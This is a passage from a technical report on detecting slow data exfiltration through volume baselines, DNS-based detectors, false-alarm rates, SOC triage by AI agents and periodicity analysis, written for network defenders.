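With H = 0.8, this model gives a correlation of 0.52 between consecutive days and still 0.12 between days 30 apart. The table shows how this correlation affects the noisy host's limit, which is 400 MB a day for a one-day window at any value of H.

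| H | Improvement from 1 to 30 days | Lowest detectable rate, 30 days | Lowest detectable rate, 365 days | Lengthening needed to halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5-fold | 73 MB a day | 21 MB a day | 4-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.8-fold | 144 MB a day | 68 MB a day | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.0-fold | 203 MB a day | 123 MB a day | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.4-fold | 285 MB a day | 222 MB a day | 1,024-fold |

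At H = 0.8, a leak at the 30-day limit removes about 6 GB in the month, compared with 2.2 GB if the days were independent. Even a one-year window at H = 0.8 has a higher limit than a 30-day window with independent traffic. CUSUM also performs worse than calculated, because its calculated delays assume independent days.

Measured values of H are mostly high. *Scaling in Internet Traffic* (Fontugne, Abry and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,176 fifteen-minute recordings from a Japanese research backbone, made between 2001 and 2014. H was typically about 0.86 before a link upgrade in 2006 and 0.94 after it. A separate three-day recording gave 0.92, and the pattern held from half a second to nine hours, the longest period the recording could test. *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Wavelet Strategy for Efficient 6G Backbone Network Telemetry* (de Lima, Hesselbach and Amazonas, 2026) reports values between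 0.77 and 0.93 for six recordings from the same archive, made between 2020 and 2025.

These recordings combine the traffic of very many machines and cover seconds to hours, whereas a leak detector adds up traffic over days. Demirci and colleagues came closer to that timescale. They took two months of downloads over a university's Wi-Fi network in 2001, removed the daily and weekly cycles, and looked only at variations with periods longer than 16 hours. They estimated H at 0.84, with a range of 0.78 to 0.90 depending on the details of the method. However, their data still combine the traffic of a whole campus, cover downloads rather than uploads, and contain little information about dependence over a month or more because they span only two months.

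Estimates of H also depend on the method. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) warns that no single estimator is infallible, and that an estimator can hide long-range dependence or find it where none exists. A value of 0.8 for one host's daily uploads is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed assumption.

An operator can check H on local data by comparing the standard deviations of egress totals over 1, 2, 4 and 8 days. Each doubling of the window should multiply the standard deviation by 2^H, which is 1.41 for independent days and 1.74 at H = 0.8. If the factor is near 1.74, the operator has little reason to pay for a much longer window.

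A well-supported explanation for long-range dependence in combined traffic is that transfer sizes are heavy-tailed. A few transfers are far larger than the rest, and they keep traffic high for long periods. Theory links the heaviness of the tail to the Hurst exponent, H, and Fontugne and colleagues found close agreement between the two in their data. For a single host, this suggests that identifying the largest legitimate transfers and giving them their own baseline may help more than adding another month of history.

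### Weekly cycles, annual cycles and changes of workload

The weekly cycle is the easiest regular cycle for a detector to subtract. Suppose a workstation sends 250 MB on each weekday and 75 MB on each weekend day, an average of 200 MB a day. A 30-day window contains between 8 and 10 weekend days, so its total varies between 5,750 and 6,100 MB depending on the day it starts. A 28-day window always contains 8 weekend days and totals 5,600 MB. For a host with little other variation, the 350 MB spread in the 30-day totals could hide a leak of more than 10 MB a day.

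Annual cycles can be stronger than weekly ones. Koumar and colleagues collected traffic totals for 278,466 addresses on the Czech network over 995 days and measured how much of the variation around the long-term trend each cycle explained. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median strength was 0.83 for the annual cycle, while medians for the weekly cycle ranged from 0.34 to 0.49. The network serves universities and schools, so terms and holidays probably matter more there than in most companies.

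During the summer break, about a third of the institutions sent and received less than half of their term-time volume, while another third handled at least as much as in term. A baseline learned from the whole network would suit neither group. A baseline learned from one host over 30 days can't account for the summer change either, because a forecasting model needs at least one full year of data to use the annual cycle. If a host averages 200 MB a day in term and 100 MB in summer, it could leak 100 MB a day all summer without exceeding the volume expected from its term-time baseline.

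Adjusting for the calendar improves detection modestly. Academic periods, weekends, holidays and the long-term trend together explained 44% of the daily variance in the network's total volume. Removing that share reduces the standard deviation, and therefore the lowest detectable rate, by a quarter.

Workloads also change in ways that never repeat. Most of the entities the researchers compared behaved measurably differently in the second year than in the first, and a change to the campus Wi-Fi system in November 2023 permanently raised the number of active addresses. Without retraining, a forecasting model lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy per quarter, so the researchers recommend retraining every two to three months.

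A detector with a long window also has to account for missing data and reassigned addresses. One monitoring outage on the Czech network lasted almost 16 days, and in another incident the volume recorded for an institution fell to about 43% of its usual level for two weeks. A detector that counted missing days as zeros would underestimate the total and could miss a leak. Addresses may also move between devices, several times a day on busy Wi-Fi networks, so a month's total for one address can combine traffic from many machines. The detector therefore has to match addresses to stable machine names before it adds up the traffic.

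### How a relearned baseline absorbs a leak

Frequent retraining keeps a baseline accurate, but the baseline eventually includes a steady leak as normal traffic. Suppose a detector compares the last 30 days with the 30 days before them. When a steady leak begins, the recent total rises above the earlier one, and the difference peaks on day 30. It then shrinks as the leak enters the earlier period too. By day 60 both periods contain the same amount of leaked data, so the detector can no longer catch the leak unless its rate changes.

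A leak of 50 MB a day from the noisy host produces a maximum difference of 1,500 MB. With k = 4 and independent days, the threshold is about 3,100 MB, including an allowance for error in a baseline learned from only 30 days, so the leak will probably go undetected.

One remedy is to freeze the reference period. If the operator compares a 90-day window with a baseline from a full year of clean history, the threshold is about 4.2 GB above the expected sum, and the same leak reaches it after about 85 days. But a frozen baseline goes out of date, and Koumar and colleagues recommend retraining after two to three months, which is about as long as this leak takes to detect. The operator can keep two baselines, a recent one for short windows and an older one for long windows.

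The error in an old baseline depends on how fast the traffic drifts. Daily volume on the Czech network grew by about 5% of its weekday level per year. At that rate, a year-old baseline for a host that averages 200 MB a day would be about 10 MB a day too low, which is small compared with the leak in the example. A single host's traffic can change much faster than a whole network's, for instance when an employee changes projects.

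Peer comparison limits how much any one host can influence the baseline. *Reframing Threat Detection* (Munson, Kichen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the security company eSentire uses peer comparison in its product esINSIDER. For each measure, such as the bytes a host sends out in a month, the product trains one model for the entire network. The model's inputs exclude machine names and addresses, so it can't memorise what is normal for a particular machine. In a network of 1,000 similar hosts, a leak from one host changes the average by only a thousandth of the leak's size.

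The drawback is that hosts usually differ more from each other than from their own past. If similar workstations average from 150 to 250 MB a day, one that averages 170 MB could leak another 50 MB a day and stay within the group's range. To narrow the range, esINSIDER also considers a host's own history, but only from an earlier month that doesn't overlap the one under test, and only if the host's traffic was regular during that month. These conditions exclude a history of erratic transfers, but a steady leak that ran through the whole earlier month could still satisfy them.

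Peer comparison also fails when many peers have the same problem. Fontugne and colleagues split backbone traffic into groups and used the median across groups to filter out anomalies. This worked well until the Sasser worm of 2004 and 2005 produced so much of the traffic that the method treated it as normal.

An egress budget is a fixed cap on the total an entity may send. Because the cap isn't calculated from past traffic, a leak can't raise it, however long it runs. But an operator who raises the cap whenever a host reaches it would end up allowing for a leak's traffic, just as a learned baseline does.

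### Windows in deployed products

Several commercial products use windows of up to about a month. Splunk's User Behavior Analytics builds a daily and a weekly baseline for each user or device, and its model runs over 30 days. It flags a user or device when the outgoing bytes exceed the average by a configurable multiple of that average and also exceed an absolute minimum. If peer groups exist, it also applies a baseline for the group.

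Because this rule doesn't use the standard deviation, a server that regularly backs up 10 GB a night gets a margin proportional to that 10 GB. A kσ rule would detect much smaller leaks from the same server. On the noisy host, a kσ detector with k = 4, a seven-day window and 30 days of learning would have a limit of about 168 MB a day, assuming independent days.

Two of Splunk's models count only connections that behave like file transfers and leave out ordinary browsing, chat and video. Splunk filters this way to reduce false alarms. The filter lowers σ, but the totals then omit any data that leaves through the excluded connections.

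Microsoft Purview, a data protection suite, includes cumulative exfiltration detection. According to Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies*, this feature checks daily for users whose activity over time exceeds the organisation's norm for the past 30 days. Microsoft says it can find, for example, departing employees who take data out slowly over several days. By default it compares each user with the whole organisation, but it can also compare them with peers who use similar SharePoint sites, are close to them in the hierarchy, or have similar job titles.

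Unlike egress telemetry, Purview counts each user account's activities, such as sharing files or sending attachments, so it can detect a user who shares a few more documents each day than colleagues do, even if the files are tiny. However, a program that sends bytes directly over the network may not produce any of these activities.

eSentire's product also adds up a month of activity, and typically compares four weeks with the four weeks before. Powell's frequency-based detector looks for theft that lasts from minutes to weeks. A leak that would take a quarter or a year to stand out is therefore beyond the windows that all of these systems were built for, unless the operator adds a longer one.

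### What a detector has to store

Adding a longer window requires very little storage, because a volume detector doesn't need the original records. A network with 10,000 hosts might produce a billion flow records a day. At 100 bytes each, they take up 100 GB a day, or 36.5 TB a year. Storing a daily total for each host as an eight-byte number takes 80 kB a day, or about 29 MB a year, which is less than a millionth of the space.

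A detector can calculate the sum over any number of days from daily totals. It moves a 90-day window forward by adding the newest day and subtracting the oldest. CUSUM needs even less storage because it keeps only one running total per host, which comes to 80 kB for the entire network. The daily totals are still worth keeping because the operator can use them to test a new threshold or window on past data.

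Splitting the totals by destination makes them larger but still manageable. If each host contacts 100 destinations a day and an entry takes 24 bytes, a year of host-destination totals comes to about 8.8 GB.

Real systems save less than this because they keep more measures. Munson and colleagues report that one customer produced 12 TB of logs a day, or 600 GB after compression. That customer's daily summaries took up 7 GB compressed, about 1% of the size of the compressed logs. Koumar and colleagues reduced 190 billion flow records to 474 GB of time series, which cover a dozen measures at intervals of ten minutes, an hour and a day. At 100 bytes each, the records would have taken up 19 TB, about 40 times as much.

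Some measures can't be computed from daily totals. If a host contacts 50 distinct destinations on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, the two-day count could be anything from 50 to 100, depending on the overlap. A detector that uses distinct destinations has to store the ones it has already counted. The longest window therefore determined how much memory Sekar and colleagues' system needed.

Daily totals also remove the time of day, hide short bursts, and delay detection by up to a day. Munson and colleagues consider that delay acceptable for intrusions that last weeks or months. Their product reports the host and the dates, and an analyst then searches the original logs for those days.

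### What sampling loses

Some networks reduce the load earlier by examining only one packet in every N and multiplying the result by N. This gives the right volume on average but adds random error. Suppose a router samples one packet in 1,000 and each packet carries 1,000 bytes. The noisy host, at 200 MB a day, sends 200,000 packets, and the router samples about 200 of them. That number varies by about 14 by chance, or 14 MB after scaling up. This error hardly matters next to a σ of 100 MB, since the combined scatter is 101 MB.

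Sampling reduces sensitivity much more for a quiet host. If the host averages 5 MB a day with a σ of 1 MB, the router samples about five of its packets a day, and the sampling error is about 2.2 MB. The combined scatter is nearly 2.5 MB, so the lowest detectable rate for a one-day window rises from 4 to almost 10 MB a day. Sampling therefore reduces sensitivity most on the hosts where volume baselines work best. A longer window helps because the sampling errors on different days are independent and average out at the full square-root rate, even if the traffic doesn't.

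Sampling can miss small connections entirely. When one packet in 1,000 is sampled, a connection of ten packets has about a 1% chance of being recorded. If a host makes one such connection to the same destination every day for a month, there is a 74% chance that the destination never appears in the records. Sampled totals can still support a volume limit on a busy host, but detecting regular contact with a destination requires unsampled records.

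### What investigators need, and for how long

An alarm based on totals gives an investigator only a host and a period. The investigator needs the original flow, proxy and DNS records to find out where the data went, which account was in use and whether the transfer was legitimate. Those records cost far more to store than the totals. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, a rolling year of the billion-record network's flow logs would cost $730 a month to hold, before any charge for loading, indexing or searching them, while the 29 MB of daily totals would cost less than a cent.

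The US Office of Management and Budget's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), known as M-26-14, distinguishes continuous monitoring from hunting for intruders and investigating them afterwards. It rescinded the earlier logging memorandum, M-21-31, on 22 May 2026, saying that some of the old requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs without clear utility, were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. M-26-14 doesn't apply to national security systems or to certain defence and intelligence systems.

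M-26-14 requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months, so that analysts and automatic detectors can use them immediately. Logs must remain retrievable for a year, but agencies can keep the older ones in an archive that takes some work to restore. The memorandum's own maturity scale is less strict, requiring only three months of searchable logs at level 3, which agencies must reach within 320 days after the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes a detailed logging guide.

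Slow leaks can outlast these periods. A well-tuned CUSUM takes about 217 days on average to detect a leak of 20 MB a day from the noisy host, even if daily volumes are independent. If logs are searchable for six months, the records of the leak's first month or so would by then be available only from the archive. A leak of 5 MB a day takes about four years to detect, and by then an agency that keeps logs for one year has deleted the first three years of records. Daily totals for all 10,000 hosts over four years would take up about 117 MB. They would still be enough to estimate how much data had left, but would not show where it went.

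## How far do false alarms limit sensitivity in real networks?

The detection limits calculated so far mostly assume that harmless traffic follows a bell curve, which determines how many false alarms each threshold will cause. In a real network, the only way to find that number is to run the detector and count. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for leaks through DNS lookups, in which a program puts data into the names it looks up and whoever runs the domain's name server receives it.

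### Why the limit can't be zero

*Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) describes a leak in which an infected machine looks up one name a day under a domain that the attacker controls. The machine chooses between two ordinary names, so each lookup carries one bit, and a year of lookups carries 365 bits, or about 46 bytes. Both lookups appear harmless, so neither an analyst nor a program could recognise the leak without a great deal of other information.

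The same argument applies to any permitted connection on which a program can choose between two ordinary actions. An organisation therefore can't rule out every leak and has to decide how much data may leak unnoticed. Lowering that limit means more investigations, and Paxson and colleagues measured the increase.

### Counting information instead of bytes

A simple byte limit on DNS lookups raises too many alarms. On one day in 2011, about 9,400 hosts at a US national laboratory made 35 million lookups, and more than 76,000 of the names were at least 100 bytes long. Antivirus, backup and music services produce long, random-looking names. The researchers tested a limit of 4,096 bytes a day on the total length of the names each client sent to each domain. This raised 200 times as many alarms as their own method.

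Their method estimates how much information the lookups could carry. For each client and registered domain (such as example.com, including all names under it), it collects a day's lookups and separates the three things a sender could vary: the names, the record types, and the time between lookups, in 10-millisecond steps. It compresses each of these with several standard programs, with and without first replacing repeated values with short numbers, and keeps the smallest result for each. It flags the domain if the three results total at least 4,096 bytes.

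The compression is lossless, so every possible series of lookups has a different compressed form. If a payload is equally likely to be any of 2ⁿ messages, very few of them can have a compressed form much shorter than n bits. For practical purposes, the result is therefore an upper limit on the data that left by these three routes, however the sender encoded it. In tests with known leaks, the estimates were 5% to 11% above the true size.

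The researchers applied the method to 230 billion lookups. Three of the networks, at two research laboratories and a supercomputer centre, had records for individual clients, which a per-client limit requires. In the first week, the method flagged 3 to 16 domains at each. After that, it left out domains an analyst had already cleared, and flagged 2.0, 1.1 and 0.15 new ones in a typical week at the three networks. The researchers summarize this as one or two investigations a week for an enterprise.

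That is a light workload for such a low limit. A leak of 4 kB a day adds up to about 1.5 MB a year and is a thousandth of the 4 MB a day that a one-day volume baseline can detect on a quiet host with σ = 1 MB. Most clients send very little information to most domains once compression has removed the repetition, so a small leak stands out. But the limit applies to each client-domain pair, so Paxson and colleagues suggest adding a second limit for all of a client's lookups combined. The method also no longer reports leaks through domains on the cleared list.

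Across all the networks, the method found 59 confirmed tunnels, which are connections that carry other data inside DNS lookups. The researchers didn't show that any of them was used for data theft. Laboratory staff had set up two to get free internet access at paid Wi-Fi hotspots. The other 57 were in traffic collected from many organisations' name servers, where the researchers couldn't separate individual clients and used a limit of 10 kB a day. Of these, 42 came from an anti-censorship product and 10 from a company offering free Wi-Fi access. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining five.

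On the three networks with per-client records, the method flagged 833 domains over several years. Two were tunnels and four had links to malware. About three quarters were harmless services, and many of the rest came from misconfigured machines.

At one of the laboratories, lowering the limit from 4,096 to 256 bytes a day increased the workload from roughly 2 domains a week to 100. The workload was approximately proportional to the limit raised to the power −1.38, so halving the limit multiplied the workload by 2.6. If this relationship held down to one bit a day, the laboratory would get more than three million alarms a week. Its machines looked up only about 65,000 domains on a sample day, so the method would flag nearly every domain long before the limit got that low.

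### Watching each domain for six hours

*Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, by Asaf Nadler, Avi Aminov and Asaf Shabtai, presents a detector for malware that sends short messages, such as single card numbers. The detector groups lookups from all clients by domain. Every hour, it calculates six measures from each domain's last six hours of lookups, including the number of different names, their average length and how random their characters are. An isolation forest then scores each domain. This machine learning method repeatedly splits the data at random, which isolates unusual points in fewer splits than ordinary ones.

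The researchers trained the detector on one day of traffic from resolvers run by Akamai, a large internet infrastructure company, and assumed it was clean. They set the threshold so that about four of 210,000 harmless examples exceeded it, a false alarm rate of 0.002%. They then added simulated leaks to later traffic, which averaged 35 million lookups an hour.

Two of the simulations used tunnelling tools. A third copied the malware from the 2014 card theft at Home Depot, with three lookups a second, and the fourth copied a program that contacts its controller every 1.5 seconds. The detector caught all four, including both kinds of malware within the first hour. Two older detectors that the researchers rebuilt for comparison caught only the tunnels. Over six days, the new detector wrongly flagged 18 domains, 12 of them belonging to security services. After two days, it added at most one new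 false alarm a day.

The paper gives a detection limit of "0.11b/s", which its arithmetic shows to be bytes per second. The limit comes from a filter that saves computing time by skipping any domain with fewer than ten different subdomains in six hours. Ten names of the maximum length, 255 bytes, amount to about 0.12 bytes per second over that period. The detector misses any leak that the filter removes, but it may also miss leaks just above the limit. The slowest simulated leak made 14,400 lookups in six hours, 1,440 times the filter's minimum.

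### The measured price of fewer false alarms

*Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai) measures how the detection limit changes with the false alarm rate. Its detector, ibHH, runs on the resolver and has to work in a small, fixed amount of memory. It keeps counters for up to 1,000 domains and clears them every two minutes. Each counter estimates the total length of the distinct subdomains that clients have looked up under one domain, so repeated lookups of the same subdomain don't increase the estimate.

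The counters use HyperLogLog, which converts each item into a random-looking binary number and stores only the longest runs of leading zeros. A run of l zeros usually takes about 2ˡ different items to appear, so the longest run gives a rough count of the different items. ibHH enters a separate item for each character of a name, so the result estimates the number of characters instead of names. In one comparison, ibHH used 1.6 MB of memory and the compression method used 237 MB.

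The researchers used lookups from about 130,000 hosts. On a day of training traffic, they looked for the lowest threshold that kept false alarms within a chosen share of the hosts. The thresholds apply to each domain, and the last column gives them as daily totals.

| Accepted false alarm rate | Hosts falsely flagged | Threshold | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,300 | 0.7 bytes per second | 60 kB |
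| 0.1% | 130 | 5 bytes per second | 430 kB |
| 0.01% | 13 | 65 bytes per second | 5.6 MB |
| 0.001% | 1–2 | 275 bytes per second | 24 MB |

Cutting false alarms a thousandfold raised the threshold almost 400-fold. If the traffic followed a bell curve, the same cut would require raising k from 2.3 to 4.3, which less than doubles the threshold's distance above the average. The difference comes from a small number of harmless domains that receive far more information than the rest. Paxson and colleagues' power law has a similar shape. Calculations based on a bell curve can therefore badly underestimate how far the threshold must rise to achieve a low false alarm rate, at least for DNS.

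The rates in the table are targets for the training day. In the six-day test, the strictest threshold for leaks, 0.7 bytes per second, produced false alarms on just under 0.4% of hosts, because the researchers had added two allowlists of domains to ignore. One contains a million popular sites. The other contains every domain the detector flagged on a day they presumed clean, so the domain used by a leak already running that day would be on it.

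Ozery and colleagues also compared windows of 120, 600 and 1,800 seconds, keeping the threshold at 10 bytes per second. With 1,000 counters and no allowlists, the number of flagged domains fell from 41 to 26 and then to 14 as the window lengthened. Each window caught three leaks, but the longest missed one when the detector had only 100 counters. With 1,000 counters and both allowlists, switching from the shortest window to either longer window reduced the number of flagged domains only from four to three. The comparison doesn't show how far a longer window could lower the detectable leak rate, because the researchers kept the threshold rate fixed and let the permitted total per window rise from 1,200 to 18,000 bytes.

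The researchers also ran ibHH on three weeks of unlabelled traffic from 753 organisations, using the last 13 days as the test period. At a threshold of 6 bytes per second, it flagged 17 domains, and the researchers judged two to be correct detections. Neither was an actual theft, since one domain belonged to a security company that simulates thefts to test its customers' defences and the other to a provider of private connections that tunnels through DNS.

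### Why the three limits are hard to compare

The table shows the lowest limit from each study and the conditions behind it.

| | Compression | Isolation forest | ibHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | One client and one domain | One domain, all clients | One domain, all clients |
| Detection window | 1 day | 6 hours | 2 minutes |
| Stated limit | 0.047 bytes per second | 0.11 bytes per second | 0.7 bytes per second |
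| False alarms | 1–2 domains a week per site | 18 domains in 6 days | About 430 hosts of 130,000 in 6 days |
| Domains left out | Those an analyst has cleared | Those with few subdomains | Popular ones, and those flagged on a clean day |

The compression method's limit is about 15 times lower than ibHH's, but much of the gap may come from the difference in window length. A threshold of 0.7 bytes per second over two minutes is only 84 characters, which a single long lookup can exceed. A day-long window averages out such brief peaks. The limits also apply to different entities. Ten machines leaking to the same domain share one allowance under ibHH, but each has its own under the compression method.

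When Ozery and colleagues ran the compression method on their own data, its threshold at a 1% false alarm rate was 0.9 bytes per second, or about 78 kB a day, which is 19 times the threshold in the original study. The method's threshold can therefore vary widely with the network, the accepted false alarm rate and the details of the setup.

None of the three studies tested a leak as slow as its stated limit. A detector that counts characters should raise an alarm for a steady leak above its threshold. But ibHH has only 1,000 counters, and when they run out it drops the domains that are least likely to have many different names. A slow leak on a busy resolver could therefore lose its counter before it reached the threshold.

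Ozery and colleagues report that, with the threshold at 275 bytes per second, ibHH caught 92% of the hosts running a program that makes one lookup every 1.5 seconds. But a DNS name can have at most 255 characters, so that program can't send more than 170 bytes per second. Either the simulated lookups arrived faster than the paper describes, or the thresholds don't translate directly into leak rates.

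### Newer tests use generated traffic

*Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested detectors on data leaks through encrypted DNS lookups, using only the size and timing of the traffic. Two of the machine learning models flagged all 37 flows of a low-speed leak and 253 of the 255 flows of a leak designed for stealth. A simpler model, logistic regression, flagged none of the low-speed flows and 18 of the stealthy ones. A detector that flagged all traffic would score 100% on this measure, so these detection rates don't show how low an organisation could set its threshold without getting too many false alarms.

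In *UFU-Do53-EXF and UFU-DoH-EXF*, Borges and Miani (2026) built two public datasets, one for ordinary DNS lookups and one for encrypted ones, using the same files and the same small cloud laboratory for both. They point out that earlier datasets use different units, so a difference between two published scores may come from the data rather than the detectors. Their harmless traffic is scripted from a list of popular sites, which makes the experiment repeatable but leaves out the misconfigured machines and unusual services that cause many false alarms in real networks.

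The older results also may not hold when lookups are encrypted, because all three detectors have to read the names. Ozery and colleagues recommend following the US National Security Agency's advice to block encrypted lookups that bypass the organisation's own resolver. The resolver can still read the names it handles, so a detector running there keeps working.

### Base rates in a large network

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common leaks are. If a fraction b of hosts is leaking, the detector catches a fraction d of them, and it falsely flags a fraction f of the clean hosts, then the share of alarms that are real is

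bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of hosts that leak. The table shows the formula's results for a network of 100,000 hosts, assuming that the detector catches every leak. Here, f is the share of clean hosts flagged per week.

| False alarm rate per host per week | False alarms a week | Real alarms if 10 hosts leak | Real alarms if 1 host leaks |
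|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 91% | 50% |

Test results can look much better than this because researchers usually add many leaks. In the ibHH experiment, 1% of the 130,000 hosts were leaking, and at the lowest threshold about 75% of the alarms were real. If only one host had been leaking and the number of false alarms had been the same, about 0.2% of the alarms would have been real.

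A threshold that is too low can even reduce the number of large leaks that analysts find. Suppose ten hosts have leaks large enough to raise an alarm at every setting in the table, and analysts can investigate 20 alarms a week. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, they get 20 alarms and find all ten leaks. At 1%, they get 1,010 alarms, and a random 20 of those include 0.2 leaks on average. Investigating the largest excesses first would avoid much of this loss, but the small leaks that the lower threshold was meant to catch would then be last in the queue.

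### How much time analysts have

In many organisations, alarms go to a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts first decide which to close and which to investigate, a step called triage. The analysts also handle alarms from many other detectors, so a leak detector gets only part of their time.

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. It also cites the institute's 2025 survey, in which two thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts and nearly half of all alerts were not investigated. A vendor sponsored the paper, which argues for using AI in SOCs. Lemon (2025) found in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* that false positives were the leading operational burden.

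Ten minutes may be far too little time to investigate a suspected slow leak, since the analyst has to find out what a destination is for and whether weeks of traffic to it were legitimate. Respondents to a vendor's survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), said an investigation takes about 75 minutes on average. At that pace, the 1,010 weekly alarms in the example would take about 1,260 hours, or more than 30 people working full time. The 20 alarms at the 0.01% rate would take 25 hours.

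If analysts ignore half of a detector's alarms at random, its effective detection rate falls by half. A published detection limit therefore holds only if analysts have time to investigate every alarm.

### Can AI triage pay for lower thresholds?

AI tools could let an organisation lower its thresholds by speeding up investigations or by closing harmless alarms automatically. Quicker investigations help only modestly. Users of AI in Prophet Security's survey reported that it cut investigation time by about a third on average, which would let the same analysts handle 1.5 times as many alarms. Under Paxson and colleagues' power law, that would lower the limit from 4,096 to about 3,050 bytes a day per client and domain. Handling ten times as many alarms would lower it to about 770 bytes.

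Closing alerts automatically could save much more time, and the practice predates current language models. *CORTEX* (2025) describes earlier systems that learned from analysts' decisions and reportedly reduced workload by a useful amount while missing few attacks. But *REFINE* (2026) notes that an organisation's triage criteria change over time, so a system with fixed criteria goes out of date. It also cites research in which analysts used language models mainly to understand alerts and seldom to decide on them. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of SOCs used AI tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

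In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can decide for themselves which alerts to close and which to pass to an analyst. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network under attack. For each of 1,247 alerts, an agent could search the surrounding logs before deciding. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 alerts that came from the attack.

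The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it in a separate context, and a third decides. The system has stricter evidence requirements for closing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, which implies that it passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. A small open-weight model, which an organisation could run on its own computers, did almost as well in the same system.

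If these rates held for leak alarms, only about 12 of 1,000 weekly false alarms would need an analyst. The network in the example could then run ibHH at the 60 kB threshold with roughly the same workload as at the 5.6 MB threshold, which would lower its detection limit by a factor of more than 90.

However, the test doesn't support such a large improvement for slow leaks. None of the attack phases involved data exfiltration, and nearly all the attack alerts came from noisy scanning of a web server. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a rule that escalated only these two types would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Alarms from a volume baseline are harder to separate, because a leak and a harmless upload can trigger the same rule with the same number of bytes.

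The agents' mistakes also matter for slow leaks. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five common designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Reviewing a decision in the same context often made it worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. An agent investigating a slow leak could easily get empty results, because the individual transfers may not have triggered any other alert and the earliest logs may be in an archive that the agent can't search.

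## What gives a slow leak away besides its volume?

The lower the rate of a leak, the longer it takes to move its payload. At 10 MB a day, 1 GB takes 100 days. A detector that compares daily totals with a threshold may never raise an alarm, but the logs show contact with the same destination on all 100 days. If the sender uses a single connection throughout, it stays open for 100 days, which is unusual. A slow leak therefore requires either many transfers or very long ones, which a detector can count and time however little data they carry.

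Most research on such patterns looks for beaconing, in which malware regularly contacts a server its operator controls to get instructions. Beacons carry very little data, so detectors can't rely on volume to find them.

### Persistence

Persistence is how regularly a host contacts a destination across many time windows, regardless of volume. *Method and system for detecting and reducing botnet activity* (Chandrashekar, Giroire and colleagues, 2011), an Intel patent, describes a detector that gives each destination a persistence value based on the number of time windows in which a host connected to it. The detector raises an alert if the value exceeds a threshold, and an operator can whitelist known safe destinations.

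Suppose the noisy host, whose daily egress volume has a standard deviation of 100 MB, leaks 1 MB a day to one server. Over 30 days the leak adds 30 MB to a total with a standard deviation of about 550 MB, so a volume baseline for the host has almost no chance of catching it. But the host contacts the server every day. A detector that alarms when a host contacts the same server on 24 days out of 30 would catch the leak on day 24, even if the leak were only 1 kB a day.

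The share of time windows in which a host contacts a server depends on the length of the window. A host that contacts a server once a day does so in every daily window but in only one of 24 hourly windows, so a detector needs several window lengths to cover both fast and slow patterns. An office computer that is off at weekends can't contact anything on more than about 22 days out of 30, so a fairer measure divides by the number of days the computer was active.

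Many harmless programs are as persistent as a slow leak. Backup software, monitoring tools and update checkers contact the same servers every day for years. A whitelist learned from past traffic filters out most of these servers, but it also filters out the destination of any leak that was already running.

### Regularity in time and size

A program that runs on a timer leaves nearly equal gaps between its connections. Gaps of 59, 60 and 61 minutes have a standard deviation of one minute. Gaps of 2, 18 and 160 minutes, which are more typical of a person, also average 60 minutes but have a standard deviation of 87. Upload sizes can be regular too. Sizes of 990, 1,000 and 1,010 bytes vary by about 1%, which suggests that a program cut the uploads to a fixed length.

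*Modeling, Analysis, and Characterization of Periodic Traffic on a Campus Edge Network* (Haffey, Arlitt and Williamson, 2018) measures how common regular timing is in ordinary traffic, using seven weeks of connection records from the University of Calgary, which has about 35,000 students and staff. It groups connections between the same two hosts on the same port, and counts a group as periodic if it has at least four connections and the standard deviation of the gaps between them is less than about 0.7 seconds.

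The researchers found 244,569 cases. Peer-to-peer programs, which connect users' computers directly to each other, caused almost half of them. Some of these programs were malware, but many of the other cases came from update checks, backups, log uploads and clock synchronisation. When the researchers analysed each day separately, they found an average of about 5,000 cases, far too many for analysts to investigate.

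Most of these patterns (71%) lasted less than an hour. Only 232 continued at regular intervals for essentially the whole seven weeks, and 112 of those were clock synchronisation. An analyst could review 232 cases by hand, but they might not include a slow leak from an ordinary laptop, because people switch laptops off and move them between networks, which interrupts any regular pattern. A test strict enough to exclude most harmless traffic would therefore also miss many leaks.

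Autocorrelation tolerates interruptions better. It compares a series of measurements with a delayed copy of itself, so traffic that repeats every 30 minutes matches a copy delayed by 30 minutes, even if a few transfers are late or missing. Apruzzese, Marchetti and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying malicious hosts involved in periodic communications*, applied it to a week of traffic from a network of nearly 10,000 hosts. They totaled the bytes between each pair of internal and external hosts in five-minute steps and tested one day at a time. They used VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies, to decide which external hosts were malicious.

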